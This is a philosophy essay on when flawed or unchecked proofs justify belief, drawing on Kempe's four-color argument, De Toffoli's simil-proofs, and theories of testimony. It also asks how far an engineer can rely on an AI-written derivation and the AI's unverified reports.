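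A Gettier case is a belief that is true and justified but isn't knowledge, because the person is right only by luck. Barton (2023), in *Mathematical Gettier Cases and Their Implications*, argues that such cases can and do occur in mathematics on a fallibilist conception of justification. He observes that they seem impossible at first because, on an infallibilist conception, justification requires a proof, and a proof guarantees truth. Kempe looks like a good example on the fallibilist conception, but he isn't a Gettier case on the infallibilist one because it doesn't count him as justified.

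### Justified or excused

A defender of the proof requirement has to say that Kempe's argument never justified his belief, even in 1879. On this view, it was plausible at the time to think that he was justified and that he knew the result, but both were false. The same applies to the reviewers and to everyone else who believed the conjecture because they had followed his argument.

This sounds harsh, so defenders usually add that Kempe was excused. A driver who goes through a stop sign hidden by a branch has broken the rule, but nobody should blame her. Similarly, Kempe's argument didn't entitle him to his belief, but he couldn't reasonably have been expected to see this. Jessica Brown calls this defense the "excuse maneuver" and criticizes it. De Toffoli also thinks it fails, and gives four replies.

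She argues first that Kempe's conduct was exemplary, so "excused" is too weak a word for it. His argument was meticulous, which is why the mistake took so long to find, and other mathematicians had endorsed it. He plausibly met whatever standard applies to someone in his position.

A committed opponent can resist this by distinguishing a person's conduct from its result. A cook who follows every hygiene rule may still serve contaminated food. Likewise, someone may reason carefully and still lack a proof, which is what the requirement demands. The opponent can also accept that the reviewers' approval gave Kempe a reason to believe the conjecture, but only an indirect one, because it comes from other people's opinion of his argument and not from the argument itself.

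De Toffoli also objects that the opponent draws too few distinctions. She compares Kempe with two invented mathematicians. Mr. Absent is sloppy and believes the four-color conjecture because of a hasty argument full of glaring mistakes. Ms. Acid is brilliant and meticulous, but she mistakes the same argument for a proof because a rival has secretly drugged her. None of the three has a proof, so none is justified under the proof requirement. If the opponent says only that Kempe is excused, Mr. Absent and Ms. Acid end up in the same category, although only Mr. Absent is to blame.

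This is probably the weakest of the four, because the opponent can just add another distinction. De Toffoli herself mentions one in a footnote, Clayton Littlejohn's "exemption", which covers people who lack the rational capacities they would need to be answerable for their responses, for instance because they are incapacitated. Kempe would then be excused, Ms. Acid exempt, and Mr. Absent neither. Wu's two levels could also help, since Kempe had good reason to judge that his belief was justified and Mr. Absent didn't. De Toffoli may still object that these distinctions leave out how much better Kempe's argument was than the hasty one. But the opponent can recognize this too, because most of Kempe's steps were correct and enough to prove the five color theorem.

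The other two replies concern skepticism. Nevin Climenhaga, who defends infallibilism about knowledge, says the main objection to it is that people would know far less than we ordinarily suppose. De Toffoli raises a similar worry about mathematical justification, based on the history of mathematics. Some of Euclid's arguments don't follow from his axioms, because he relied on diagrams or visual imagination at certain points. For example, a line that enters a triangle through one side has to leave through another. Anyone can see this, but it isn't among Euclid's axioms, and Moritz Pasch made it an explicit axiom only in the late nineteenth century. Mathematics in general had similar gaps before then. If mathematical justification requires a proof in the modern sense, it seems that nobody before the nineteenth century was mathematically justified in believing anything.

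Bertrand Russell came close to accepting this when he wrote in 1903 that the eighteenth century had probably not produced "any single logically correct piece of mathematical reasoning". Most people would rather give up the proof requirement than conclude that Euclid had no justification for his theorems.

The opponent can avoid Russell's conclusion by using a looser notion of proof. She could say that Euclid relied on an unstated but true premise, and that his arguments become valid once someone adds it. Kempe's argument could not have been repaired so simply. De Toffoli also distinguishes the two cases, saying that Euclid's problem lay in his underlying system, whereas Kempe made a significant mistake in his argument.

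But then the opponent has to explain how much repair an argument can need and still be a proof. Adding Pasch's axiom seems acceptable, and adding a century of work and a computer calculation doesn't, but many cases fall in between. She also has to explain what justified Euclid in believing the unstated premise. If she says that it looked obviously true in the diagram, she has accepted that an appearance was part of his justification. This reply is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a proof must be fully formal, and it pushes everyone else toward a less clear-cut requirement.

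De Toffoli's final reply is that standards of proof have become stricter before and will probably do so again. She suggests that mathematicians may even come to require machine-checked proofs, in which a small trusted program has verified every step. If today's arguments turn out not to be genuine proofs under later standards, then today's mathematicians aren't justified either.

The opponent has a good answer to part of this, which is that an argument whose steps all follow doesn't stop being a proof because people later insist on writing out more steps. De Toffoli herself points out that past refinements had little effect on which theorems mathematicians accepted. So the prospect of stricter standards gives us reason to be less sure which of our beliefs are justified, but it doesn't show that none are. Wu's two levels would lead us to expect this.

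But the proof requirement then becomes hard to use. Kempe could have known the requirement and still believed his conclusion, because he thought he had met it. Telling the engineer to accept only genuine proofs wouldn't help her much either, since she is reading the derivation to find out whether it is one. De Toffoli concedes that her replies won't persuade a convinced infallibilist, and I think she is right, at least where the nature of justification is concerned. Her replies are a stronger objection to the idea that a reviewer could use the proof requirement to decide when to stop checking.

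### Why proof is worth having when provers make mistakes

If mathematicians are this fallible, it may seem odd that they insist on proofs, since some other methods make fewer mistakes. Hamami, in *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics*, calls this the reliability argument. One of his examples is the Miller-Rabin test, which checks whether a large number is prime. A computer picks smaller numbers at random and looks for a "witness", a number with a property that shows the large number is composite. A prime has no witnesses, but for any composite number above 4, at least three quarters of the smaller numbers are witnesses. A composite number therefore passes one draw at most a quarter of the time, and ten draws less than once in a million.

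Few people check long proofs that reliably. The mathematicians Jonathan Borwein and David Bailey, whom Hamami quotes, guess that perhaps 50 or 100 people alive could digest Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They argue that many computer results are more secure than the theorem if there is even a one percent chance that all of those people have overlooked the same subtle error.

Hamami accepts the reliability argument but says the comparison depends on how much effort goes into each method. Euclid's short proof that there are infinitely many primes, which readers have examined for centuries, is more reliable than a Miller-Rabin test with two draws. But you can always make the test more reliable by adding draws, just as you can make a proof more reliable by having more people check it for longer. He concludes that neither method is more reliable in principle.

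He thinks the advantage of a proof is that people can correct it. If a proof's mistakes are all repairable, mathematicians with enough time and energy should be able to find and fix them in a finite number of rounds, and the corrected proof will guarantee the result. More draws make the Miller-Rabin test's finding that a number is prime more reliable, but never guarantee it. Similarly, someone in 1879 who had colored ten thousand maps with four colors would have had decent evidence for the conjecture, with no faulty step for Heawood to find. But those maps would have given later mathematicians much less to work with than Kempe's argument did.

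This is a good reason to want arguments written out as proofs, but it doesn't establish the proof requirement. Hamami says that mathematical practice allows a proof to be flawed when someone produces it, but requires mathematicians to repair it over time, or reject it if they can't. We can infer little from this about what Kempe was justified in believing in 1879. People also get no sign when the last mistake has been removed, so they can have a guarantee without knowing that they have it. And finding a mistake can take too long. Heawood found Kempe's after eleven years, and the engineer's colleagues want to give the agents access this evening.

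### Whether correctness is what makes a proof valuable

Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, question the focus on correctness, arguing that it is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value. By a "correct" proof they mean one that somebody could translate into a formal system, where explicit rules govern every step. On the Standard View, which Hamami has defended, this is what makes an ordinary proof rigorous. By "epistemic value" they mean being suited to the purposes that proofs serve in mathematics.

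A correct proof isn't sufficient, because it can establish something trivial or be so hard to follow that nobody learns anything from it. Discussing the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof of the four color theorem, the mathematician William Thurston said that people had little doubt the theorem was true but wanted to understand why.

They argue that correctness isn't necessary by citing mistakes that led to further research. Henri Poincaré's *Analysis Situs* (1895) launched algebraic topology, now a major field of mathematics, but it was full of errors that five supplements didn't fully settle. It falsely claimed, for example, that a certain algebraic test is enough to identify the three-dimensional sphere. That mistake led Poincaré to a counterexample and then to the Poincaré conjecture, which occupied mathematicians for a century. They also cite Frege. Just before the last volume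 of his work on the foundations of arithmetic came out, Russell wrote to him that its assumptions led to a contradiction. Frege's failure helped start decades of research on set theory and the limits of formal systems.

None of this weakens the proof requirement much, because an argument can be valuable without justifying its conclusion. Weatherall and Wolfson themselves say that an incorrect proof can't justify anything on its own, and that satisfactory justification ultimately needs correct arguments. Frege's case even fits the requirement quite well, since a valid derivation from contradictory axioms gives nobody a good reason to believe its conclusion.

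They disagree with the Standard View mainly about where justification comes from. They think it comes from the whole process in which mathematicians look for counterexamples, try out techniques, connect a result to others and refine the argument. Logicians designed formal systems to capture reasoning that mathematicians already accepted, so we should expect good proofs to be formalizable. They compare the claim that formalizability makes these proofs good to the claim that the earth orbits the sun because our theory of gravity predicts it.

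Much of what they value doesn't matter to the engineer. She wants to know whether the backups are safe, and a dull proof that taught her nothing else would do. But they also claim that the marks on a page, without the activity that normally produces and tests them, are no evidence of whether a proof is correct. This goes too far if it means that she can't learn anything by checking the steps herself. It is more plausible as a warning about how much to infer from a polished text. Kempe's argument was wrong even though other mathematicians had scrutinized it, and the engineer's derivation has so far had only one reader.

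## A middle view: arguments that meet a competent community's standards

De Toffoli agrees with Huemer that a flawed argument can justify a belief, and Kempe is her main example. But she thinks it isn't enough for the argument to seem valid to the person who relies on it. Kempe's argument also met the standards of other competent mathematicians, and on her view this is why his belief was justified.

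### The conditions

According to De Toffoli, an argument is a simil-proof for a mathematical community M at a time t if it satisfies the standards of acceptability for proofs that M has at t. Now take a mathematician who belongs to M, and suppose that M is "well-functioning", which is a further condition. If she believes P on the basis of an argument that she takes to be a proof, her belief is mathematically justified if and only if:

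1. the argument is a simil-proof for M;
2. she has no relevant defeaters.

The first condition alone gives her prima facie justification.

What a community's journals publish is a rough guide to its standards, but a community can fail to apply its own standards. If somebody drugged every topologist, for example, they might accept an argument that the standards of topology rule out. An argument meets the standards if average members would find nothing wrong with it when they had enough time and nothing impaired them. An earlier definition, in De Toffoli's 2020 paper, also required that somebody had checked every part of the argument and accepted it.

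Standards differ between communities. For example, topologists may accept a picture where logicians would want several lines of symbols. Standards also change over time. In 1799 Carl Friedrich Gauss published an argument for the fundamental theorem of algebra, which says that every polynomial equation has a solution among the complex numbers. Mathematicians accepted the argument then but wouldn't today, because it has gaps, so it no longer counts as a simil-proof.

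Kempe's case is more puzzling. De Toffoli says Kempe's argument stopped being a simil-proof when Heawood found the mistake in 1890. But mathematicians already expected each step to follow in 1879, so it isn't obvious that their standards changed. And an average mathematician with enough time might have found the mistake then. If "enough time" means unlimited time, hardly any argument with a serious mistake is a simil-proof, and the view comes close to the proof requirement. De Toffoli presumably means the time a careful referee would spend. But then whether an argument is a simil-proof depends partly on how hard referees usually look, so a community with hurried referees would have more simil-proofs than one with patient referees.

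### Well-functioning communities

This is why the community has to be well-functioning. By De Toffoli's test, a community is well-functioning if most arguments that meet its standards have true conclusions and no damning mistakes. A damning mistake, like Kempe's, shows that the argument doesn't support its conclusion. Misprints and gaps that experts can easily fill don't count. Combinatorics and general topology pass because of their track records. Euclidean geometers also pass, despite the gaps in Euclid, because analytic geometry later incorporated their results.

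Taken literally, "most" is a weak requirement. A community would count as well-functioning if 60 out of every 100 arguments that met its standards were sound, yet anyone who relied on one of these arguments would have a 40% chance of relying on an unsound one. De Toffoli surely has a much higher proportion in mind, but she doesn't give a figure, and anyone who wanted to use her account to make decisions would need one.

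The mathematician's community has to be reliable, but she doesn't have to know that it is. Philosophers call such a condition externalist, because it can hold or fail without the person being able to tell. The requirement that her argument be a simil-proof is also externalist, since a distracted mathematician can wrongly think she has one.

### Mr. Absent and Ms. Acid

The sloppy Mr. Absent and the drugged but normally meticulous Ms. Acid rely on the same hasty argument for the four-color conjecture. Both have an inferential seeming, so Huemer's view implies a different verdict on them than De Toffoli's does. The table also includes Kempe and the Irresponsible Mathematician.

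| Person | Argument | Huemer's view | De Toffoli's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe | subtle mistake | justified | justified |
| Mr. Absent | glaring mistakes | prima facie justified, but he has a defeater | not even prima facie justified |
| Ms. Acid | glaring mistakes | justified | not even prima facie justified |
| Irresponsible Mathematician | valid but unchecked | prima facie justified, but he has a defeater | prima facie justified, but he has a defeater |

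Huemer can say that his view gives the right result for Mr. Absent, who isn't justified in the end because he has evidence that he is unreliable. De Toffoli agrees that Mr. Absent has a defeater but thinks this is the wrong explanation, because the main problem is that his argument is terrible, and it would still be terrible if he had never noticed his carelessness. Huemer's view also gives Mr. Absent and the Irresponsible Mathematician the same prima facie justification, although only one of them has a good argument.

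The reply doesn't work for Ms. Acid, because she can't find out about the drug and so has no defeater. Huemer could accept that she is justified. He says something similar about a brain in a vat, which reasons well from misleading experiences. But Ms. Acid is reasoning badly, so it is harder to say that her belief is rational and she is merely unlucky.

De Toffoli says that Ms. Acid is unjustified but excused, which is a little awkward because defenders of the proof requirement say the same about Kempe. Huemer might ask why "excused" is too weak for Kempe but strong enough for Ms. Acid, when both were careful and both had bad arguments, though hers was worse. De Toffoli can answer that Kempe's argument would have satisfied any competent reader, while Ms. Acid's would have satisfied almost none. That difference settles the matter only if we already think that justification depends on other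 readers.

The way Huemer tells his own story gives De Toffoli a better argument against him. Whenever he describes the Unfortunate Mathematician, the man is careful and his error is subtle. These are facts about the man and his proof, and the man could be wrong about both. If the error had been glaring, far fewer people would agree that he was justified, even if everything had seemed the same to him. So the example supports De Toffoli's view more than the claim that seeming correct is enough for justification.

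### Getting it right while drugged

Suppose the drugged Ms. Acid happens to write down a simil-proof. On De Toffoli's account she is mathematically justified, since her argument meets the standards and she has no defeaters. De Toffoli admits that this may look counterintuitive but accepts it, because she thinks the quality of the argument matters and not the process that led to it. For readers who can't accept it, she suggests adding a third condition, or saying that Ms. Acid has a good reason for her belief but hasn't properly based the belief on that reason.

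Another option is to look at the person's competence. Kelp (2017) develops such a theory in *Knowledge First Virtue Epistemology*, starting from the example of an archer. A shot is successful if it hits the target, competent if it comes from an ability to hit targets, and apt if it hits because it was competent. If one gust of wind blows a good archer's arrow off course and another blows it back, the shot is successful and competent but not apt. Virtue epistemologists apply the same distinctions to beliefs and say that a justified belief is a competent one. Most of them think the relevant ability is an ability to form true beliefs, but Kelp thinks it is an ability to know.

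De Toffoli agrees that this would exclude the lucky Ms. Acid, who is in no position to form competent beliefs. It could still count Kempe as justified, since people with an ability sometimes fail when they use it. But we'd have to decide which ability to consider. Kempe may have been excellent at judging ordinary arguments and poor at judging those with several interacting color swaps, just as the engineer may be reliable on two-page derivations but not on six-page ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge-First Theories of Justification* describes attempts to explain justification in terms of knowledge as controversial, and compares their short history to the older disputes over Gettier cases.

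De Toffoli also gives a reason not to rely on individual competence alone. She imagines a mathematician, Gianna, whose mathematical beliefs are nearly always true but come from a "black box" that nobody, including Gianna, can inspect. Gianna may be more reliable than any of her colleagues, and De Toffoli allows that her beliefs might be justified in some sense. But they aren't mathematically justified, because she can't give an argument for them, and when she is wrong, nobody can find the mistake. De Toffoli calls such a source "hopeless", a term she borrows from the philosopher Jonathan Weinberg, whereas simil-proofs are "hopeful" because other people can detect and correct their errors.

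Kearl (2023), in *Evidentialism and the Problem of Basic Competence*, gives competence a different role. Ed, an expert on birds, and Neil, a beginner, hear the same song, which sounds like that of a predatory bird. Neil concludes that the singer is a predatory bird, while Ed concludes only that it is either a predatory bird or a mimic. Kearl thinks that both are rational and that Ed's training explains the difference. In this case, Ed may simply have more evidence, but Kearl argues that the most basic skills, such as generalizing from observed cases, can't consist in having more evidence. If they did, a person would need further evidence about how to use that evidence, and so on, as in Carroll's story of the Tortoise. On Kearl's view, a basic skill directly gives a person prima facie justification for the inferences she makes by using it.

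Kearl's examples are simple inductive inferences, so we can't learn much from them about long deductions. But the case of Ed and Neil raises a problem for reviewers. Suppose one of the engineer's colleagues has often dealt with bugs involving empty lists. When he reads that every supervisor must approve a deletion, he thinks of agents with no supervisor and draws a more cautious conclusion than the engineer does. If her case is like Neil's, she is justified in being more confident than her colleague because she knows less. De Toffoli's view avoids this problem. Whether the derivation is good enough depends on what an average trained reader would accept, and the engineer's inexperience doesn't lower that standard.

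### When standards decay

De Toffoli's example of a community that went wrong is the Italian school of algebraic geometry, active in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Its main figures were Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi. Their classification of algebraic surfaces is generally recognized as a breakthrough, but De Toffoli and Fontanari (2022) point out in *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry* that the methods behind it don't meet the modern standard of rigor. The school later degenerated, and its members published many arguments that were incomplete or plainly wrong.

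De Toffoli and Fontanari (2023), in *Recalcitrant Disagreement in Mathematics*, look at one result of this. Between 1921 and 1949, the Italian mathematicians Enriques and Severi argued in print over a series of supposed proofs of a theorem about algebraic surfaces. Henri Poincaré had proved the theorem in 1910 using methods from analysis, but they wanted an algebraic proof. The mathematician David Mumford later wrote that no algebraic proof existed until 1960, and that "an endless and depressing controversy" had obscured this fact.

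Disputes about proofs usually end much sooner. When Heawood pointed out Kempe's mistake, nobody defended the argument for long. De Toffoli and Fontanari explain this with a norm that Kenny Easwaran calls convertibility, which says a proof should contain enough detail that anyone with a counterexample to the result (a rebutting defeater) can also find the step that fails (an undermining defeater). They blame the Italian school's instability on a gap between its general ideal of rigor and the criteria its members actually used to accept arguments.

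The school is a hard case for De Toffoli because its members couldn't easily tell when it stopped being well-functioning. Two Italian geometers a generation apart could be equally careful and give arguments equally acceptable to their colleagues. On De Toffoli's account, the first would be justified and the second wouldn't, although neither could point to any difference. Huemer would object to this just as he objects to treating two derivations differently when they seem equally good. De Toffoli can reply that approval from the second geometer's colleagues is no longer strong evidence that the argument is right. But the second geometer couldn't use this account to work out when to start worrying. The best sign would probably have been the public quarrel, which Huemer could also count as a defeater for anyone who had followed it.

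### New fields and unreadable proofs

A new field may have no track record. De Toffoli mentions symplectic geometry, a growing area whose methods have drawn criticism, and says it isn't clear whether it is reliable. But if most arguments that meet the field's standards are in fact sound, its practitioners are already justified, even though other people can't yet tell.

It can also be unclear who belongs to the community. Shinichi Mochizuki claims to have proved the abc conjecture, a major open problem in number theory. Many mathematicians think his argument has serious gaps, while others say that hardly anyone has the training to understand it. Aberdein (2022), in *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics*, treats the controversy as a possible example of a disagreement that resists rational resolution. De Toffoli's account doesn't resolve it, because she deliberately leaves open how broadly to define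 a community. The argument might be a simil-proof for the few people who work with Mochizuki's methods but not for number theorists in general. If a community is defined narrowly enough, any group of people who accept each other's arguments can have simil-proofs, and the account then depends entirely on whether the group is reliable.

De Toffoli suggests extending her view to arguments outside mathematics, but the engineer has a similar problem, because her colleagues have no record of judging six-page derivations about backup permissions. They might well accept this one, while a community of logicians who routinely check what happens when a list is empty would probably reject page four. So the derivation might be the equivalent of a simil-proof in her office but not among those logicians, and there may not be enough cases to tell whether her office is well-functioning.

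A correct proof that nobody else can check raises the opposite difficulty. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a private scholar in Germany, published a solution to the class number problem in number theory. It was so obscure that other mathematicians thought it fatally flawed, but he turned out to be right. De Toffoli says someone can have a proof and still not be mathematically justified if she can't express it in a way her peers could understand and check. She cites the mathematician Alf van der Poorten, who didn't think it was a scandal that Heegner's work went unrecognized in his lifetime. In van der Poorten's view, mathematicians who want a hearing for surprising claims should write in the language others expect, and ignoring those who don't is just "playing the odds".

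This is a reasonable policy for readers, but it is less convincing as a claim about Heegner. If he understood every step of his proof, it would be strange to say that he wasn't justified because he explained it badly, while Kempe was justified by a clear but wrong argument. De Toffoli may not have to say this, because she allows that an argument can be a simil-proof even if average experts can't follow it at the time, provided that they could understand and accept it given enough time. Mathematicians eventually accepted Heegner's work, so his argument might qualify. But then "enough time" has to mean about fifteen years for Heegner and less than eleven for Kempe.

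### Justified and true, but not known

Even if De Toffoli is right about justification, a reader who has a simil-proof of a true conclusion may not know that the conclusion is true. Barton uses De Toffoli's notion of a simil-proof to describe Gettier cases in mathematics.

His main example is a paper that Vladimir Voevodsky, who later won the Fields Medal, wrote in 1992–93. Several groups of mathematicians studied it in seminars and used it in their own work. In 1999–2000 Voevodsky lectured on the subject, and Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma couldn't be saved as stated. He proved a weaker lemma that was enough for all the applications, and published a corrected version in 2006. "This story got me scared," he wrote. In the meantime, he and everyone who relied on the main results had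 believed something true for reasons that didn't establish it.

Barton argues that some mistakes leave a mathematician justified even though she doesn't know the result. Someone might object that there are only two kinds of mistake. If the mistake is small, she still knows the result, since otherwise hardly anyone would know anything in mathematics. If it is large, the argument doesn't meet the community's standards, so she isn't justified. Barton's example of a mistake in between comes from topology. Max Dehn published an argument for what is now called Dehn's lemma in 1910, Hellmuth Kneser found a gap in it in 1929, and Christos Papakyriakopoulos proved the lemma in 1957. Barton argues that the mistake must have been subtle, since it went unnoticed for nearly twenty years, so Dehn plausibly met the standards of his time. But it took almost thirty more years to fix, which suggests that Dehn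 had missed something too important for him to know the result.

Barton also observes that mistakes are harder to find when the conclusion is true. A false result tends to contradict something mathematicians have already proved, so they know there is an error even if they can't say where. They get no such warning when the result is true. If every agent in the engineer's company happens to have a supervisor, her conclusion is true and no log entry will contradict it. If someone later adds an agent without a supervisor, the conclusion will become false, but the derivation will look as good as it did before.

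### Standards made for human mistakes

De Toffoli's definition of a simil-proof doesn't require that a person wrote the argument. If an AI system produces an argument that meets the standards of a well-functioning community, a mathematician in that community who believes the conclusion because of it seems to be justified unless she has a defeater. However, a community is well-functioning only if most of the arguments that meet its standards are sound, and the evidence that they are comes mainly from arguments that people wrote.

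Referees don't check every step equally. They have learned where people tend to go wrong, and they can reasonably skim a routine calculation by someone who has just proved a very difficult lemma. This works as long as authors who can do the hard parts rarely fail at the easy ones. If an author's mistakes fell in different places, referees who checked the same way could miss many more of them.

Suppose human mathematicians submit 100 arguments, of which 80 are sound and 20 have serious mistakes, and referees catch 16 of the 20. Of the 84 arguments they accept, 80 are sound, or about 95%. Now suppose an AI system also submits 80 sound arguments and 20 flawed ones, but its mistakes are mostly in places that referees skim, so they catch only 4. They accept 96 arguments, of which about 83% are sound. A different system might submit 96 sound arguments and only 4 flawed ones. Even if referees missed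 all 4, 96% of the accepted arguments would be sound, slightly more than for the human mathematicians. So acceptance could be weaker or stronger evidence that an argument is sound when the author is an AI system, depending on how often the system is wrong and how hard its mistakes are to spot.

De Toffoli could judge a community by all the arguments that meet its standards, whoever wrote them. But then a flood of bad machine-written arguments could make the community unreliable, and its members would lose their justification for beliefs based on human-written arguments too. Or she could judge the standards separately for each kind of author. This seems more sensible, but readers would then have to know what wrote an argument, and how that author tends to go wrong, to judge how strongly meeting the standards supports it. How much of mathematicians' confidence in acceptable-looking proofs should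 carry over to an author whose mistakes they haven't yet learned to look for?

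## Whether the default extends to arguments made by others, and to very long ones

Suppose somebody tells you that 8,633 is not a prime number. If you don't know whether he knows any arithmetic, you might hesitate to believe him. But if he adds that 8,633 is 89 × 97, you can check the claim by multiplying the two numbers, without having to find the factors yourself or trust him.

Ideally, a reader of someone else's argument only has to see that the steps follow, because the author has done the hard work of finding them. But few readers of a six-page derivation check every step. The engineer may trust the AI system about a calculation on page two, or about what the company's configuration files contain. So she may be relying on two defaults, one of accepting arguments that seem valid and another of accepting what people or machines present as true. A defense of the first doesn't automatically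 justify the second.

### Burge's acceptance principle

The philosopher Tyler Burge gave an influential defense of the second default in *Content Preservation* (1993), where he argued for what he calls the Acceptance Principle. The principle, as stated in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham, 2018), is that a person is entitled to accept a proposition that she understands and that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. If a stranger tells you that the library closes at six, you may believe him without first investigating his honesty.

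Burge uses "entitled" in a special sense. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, he calls a belief justified when reasons support it, and calls a person entitled to a belief when something other than her having reasons supports it. Young children are entitled to believe what they see, although they couldn't explain why anyone should trust eyesight. Similarly, the person asking about the library doesn't need to know why the Acceptance Principle is true.

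Burge's argument for the principle has three steps:

1. Speech and writing are signs of propositional thought, the kind of thought that can be true or false.
2. Propositional thought is a sign of a rational source.
3. Rational sources can be relied upon to present truths.

He thinks we can know all three a priori, or without evidence from the senses. Malmgren explains in *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) that the listener is entitled by default to rely on her own understanding of the words and on the rationality of their source. Evidence can defeat either entitlement, for example if she learns that she misheard or that the speaker was guessing.

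The third step is the easiest to doubt. A car dealer can be rational and still tell you the brakes are fine when they aren't. Burge can reply that a motive to lie is a stronger reason not to accept what someone says. But then a lot depends on how often speakers have such motives without the listener knowing.

In 1993, Burge held that a belief based on someone's word could be warranted purely a priori. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he later came to regard this as a large mistake, because the listener first has to perceive the words. He still thinks the listener can accept what she hears without inferring it from evidence about the speaker, so the default still holds.

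### From colleagues to computers

In "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998), Burge extended this approach to mathematical results that people get from computers. On this view, relying on a computer for part of a proof needn't turn the result into an empirical guess about the computer, any more than relying on a colleague turns it into a guess about the colleague.

This is most plausible for a program that people wrote to do a particular calculation. Its designers reasoned about the calculation and built the program to get it right, so the output ultimately comes from a rational source even if the program has no thoughts of its own.

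The argument is harder to apply to an AI system that learned to write from a vast amount of text. The first two steps start from the fact that a message is intelligible. But such a system writes intelligible sentences whether or not the reasoning in them is correct, so the engineer can infer very little from the clarity of page four about whether it is right. Even if she grants that the system is in some sense rational, the third step requires that it tends to present truths about subjects like this one.

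Other defenses of testimony may be harder to apply to machines. *Doxastic Justification and Testimonial Beliefs* (Smith, 2023) mentions philosophers who think a listener is justified because a trustworthy speaker has given her an assurance. An AI system can write "I am certain", but it isn't clear that anyone has given the engineer an assurance unless the company that built the system is willing to vouch for those words.

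### Whether trust needs evidence

Reductionists about testimony reject the Acceptance Principle. They think you shouldn't believe what people tell you unless you have positive reasons to think they are sincere and competent. The name comes from the idea that testimony reduces to other kinds of evidence, such as the speaker's record. Philosophers usually associate reductionism with David Hume and the opposing view with Thomas Reid.

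The usual argument for reductionism is that any other policy is gullible, and the usual objection is that hardly anyone could meet its demands. For example, you probably believe that Australia exists and that you were born on a certain date, but you have checked the reliability of very few of the people who told you so, and you did that mostly by asking other people.

Smith's position is in between. He imagines a friend who knows a lot about baseball and tells you that a mediocre player is now batting .350. You are surprised but believe her. If she had said that the player had a perfect average for the season, you would have looked for another explanation, such as that she was joking. Smith argues that we always use background information to form such beliefs, even when we don't notice it. He concludes that a speaker's word isn't enough by itself to justify a belief, because the listener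 must also form her belief in the right way.

If Smith is right about the psychology, people's default trust in others works as well as it does partly because they know so much about people. The engineer knows roughly what a tired colleague gets wrong and how he sounds when he is bluffing. She has much less of this knowledge about an AI system, so trusting it by default is riskier.

The main objection to reductionism is also weaker here. You can't test a stranger in the street before asking him the time, but a company can test an AI system on fifty permission problems with known answers before relying on it. When evidence of reliability is that easy to get and the backups are at stake, it is reasonable to ask for it, even if Burge is right that we don't generally need it.

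### Arguments that don't require trust in their author

Mathematicians often avoid the issue by publishing arguments that readers can check without trusting anyone. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, uses this practice to explain why mathematicians insist on proofs even though the Miller-Rabin test can be more reliable, which is the puzzle behind Hamami's reliability argument. The philosopher Don Fallis had concluded that they have no good epistemic reason to accept very long proofs but reject the test.

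Easwaran thinks the difference is that ordinary proofs are transferable, meaning that a relevant expert will become convinced of the conclusion just by considering the steps. She doesn't need to trust the author or know how he found the proof.

Someone who publishes a Miller-Rabin test as evidence that a large number is prime might list 100 numbers and show by calculation that none of them is a witness that the large number is composite. The reader can check every calculation, but the evidence is strong only if the author chose the 100 numbers at random, which the reader can't verify from the published result. A composite number can have many non-witnesses, so a dishonest author could often find 100 of them and list only those.

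A fixed public list, such as successive digits of π, would stop authors from choosing convenient numbers to try. But an author who needs only one prime from some large set could still search it for a composite number that passes with that list. The reader could also rerun the test with her own random numbers, but Easwaran replies that she would then have new evidence, not the author's proof. Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, rejects this way of drawing the distinction and argues that randomized arguments are also transferable on any suitable definition.

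Whoever is right about Miller-Rabin, it is useful to ask what a reader has to take on trust, because a mathematician can be excellent at one thing and unreliable at another. Easwaran quotes a friend's description of the great model theorist Boris Zilber as "everywhere locally wrong but globally right", because his false conjectures kept leading people to true results. It makes sense to read Zilber's papers without sharing his confidence in every line.

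Transferable proofs can leave out steps, as long as experts can see how to fill them in. Readers also skip parts they could have checked. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups takes up about 10,000 pages by dozens of mathematicians. Nobody has followed all of it, so everyone who relies on it has to trust other people for some of it, although a suitable expert could check any particular page.

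Easwaran regards computer proofs as borderline. If the author publishes the program, a reader can study it, rerun it and inspect any part of the reasoning it produces, but she still relies on a computer for the parts she doesn't inspect.

### When an AI derivation is transferable

An AI derivation can be fully transferable. If the engineer already has good reason to believe the premises and can see that each step follows, it doesn't matter whether the derivation came from an AI, a colleague or a random text generator. She isn't relying on the system to be right, so she doesn't need to settle whether it is a rational source.

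Many derivations also contain reports. Suppose page two says "I searched the configuration files and found 340 agents". That is more like an experimental result than a step in a proof. Scientists can't make their experiments transferable, so they describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat them. The engineer could ask for the search command and run it herself. Until she does, she is relying on the system to have done the search and reported the result correctly.

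A claim such as "I checked 30 randomly chosen agents, and all of them have supervisors" has the same problem as the published Miller-Rabin test. Even if the engineer looks up all 30 and finds their supervisors, she can't tell from the list whether the choice was random. She would do better to choose 30 agents at random herself, or to check all 340.

Gaps can also leave a reader relying on testimony instead of argument, as happened to the reader who simply agreed with the jump in Chudnoff's counting textbook. If the derivation contains the line "It follows by a standard argument that no request can bypass this check", it may be transferable to a security specialist who knows the standard argument, but not to the engineer.

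Even when an argument is fully transferable, how confident the engineer should be after finding no mistake depends partly on how often the author makes them, as with the referees and their 100 submissions. She still doesn't need the author's record as a premise.

### Memory in a long deduction

Someone following a long argument also has to rely on her own earlier judgments, because by step 200 she can't still have the reasons for step 12 in mind. According to *Can A Priori Justified Belief Be Extended Through Deduction?*, the philosopher Roderick Chisholm concluded that the result of a lengthy deduction isn't known a priori, because it depends on memory.

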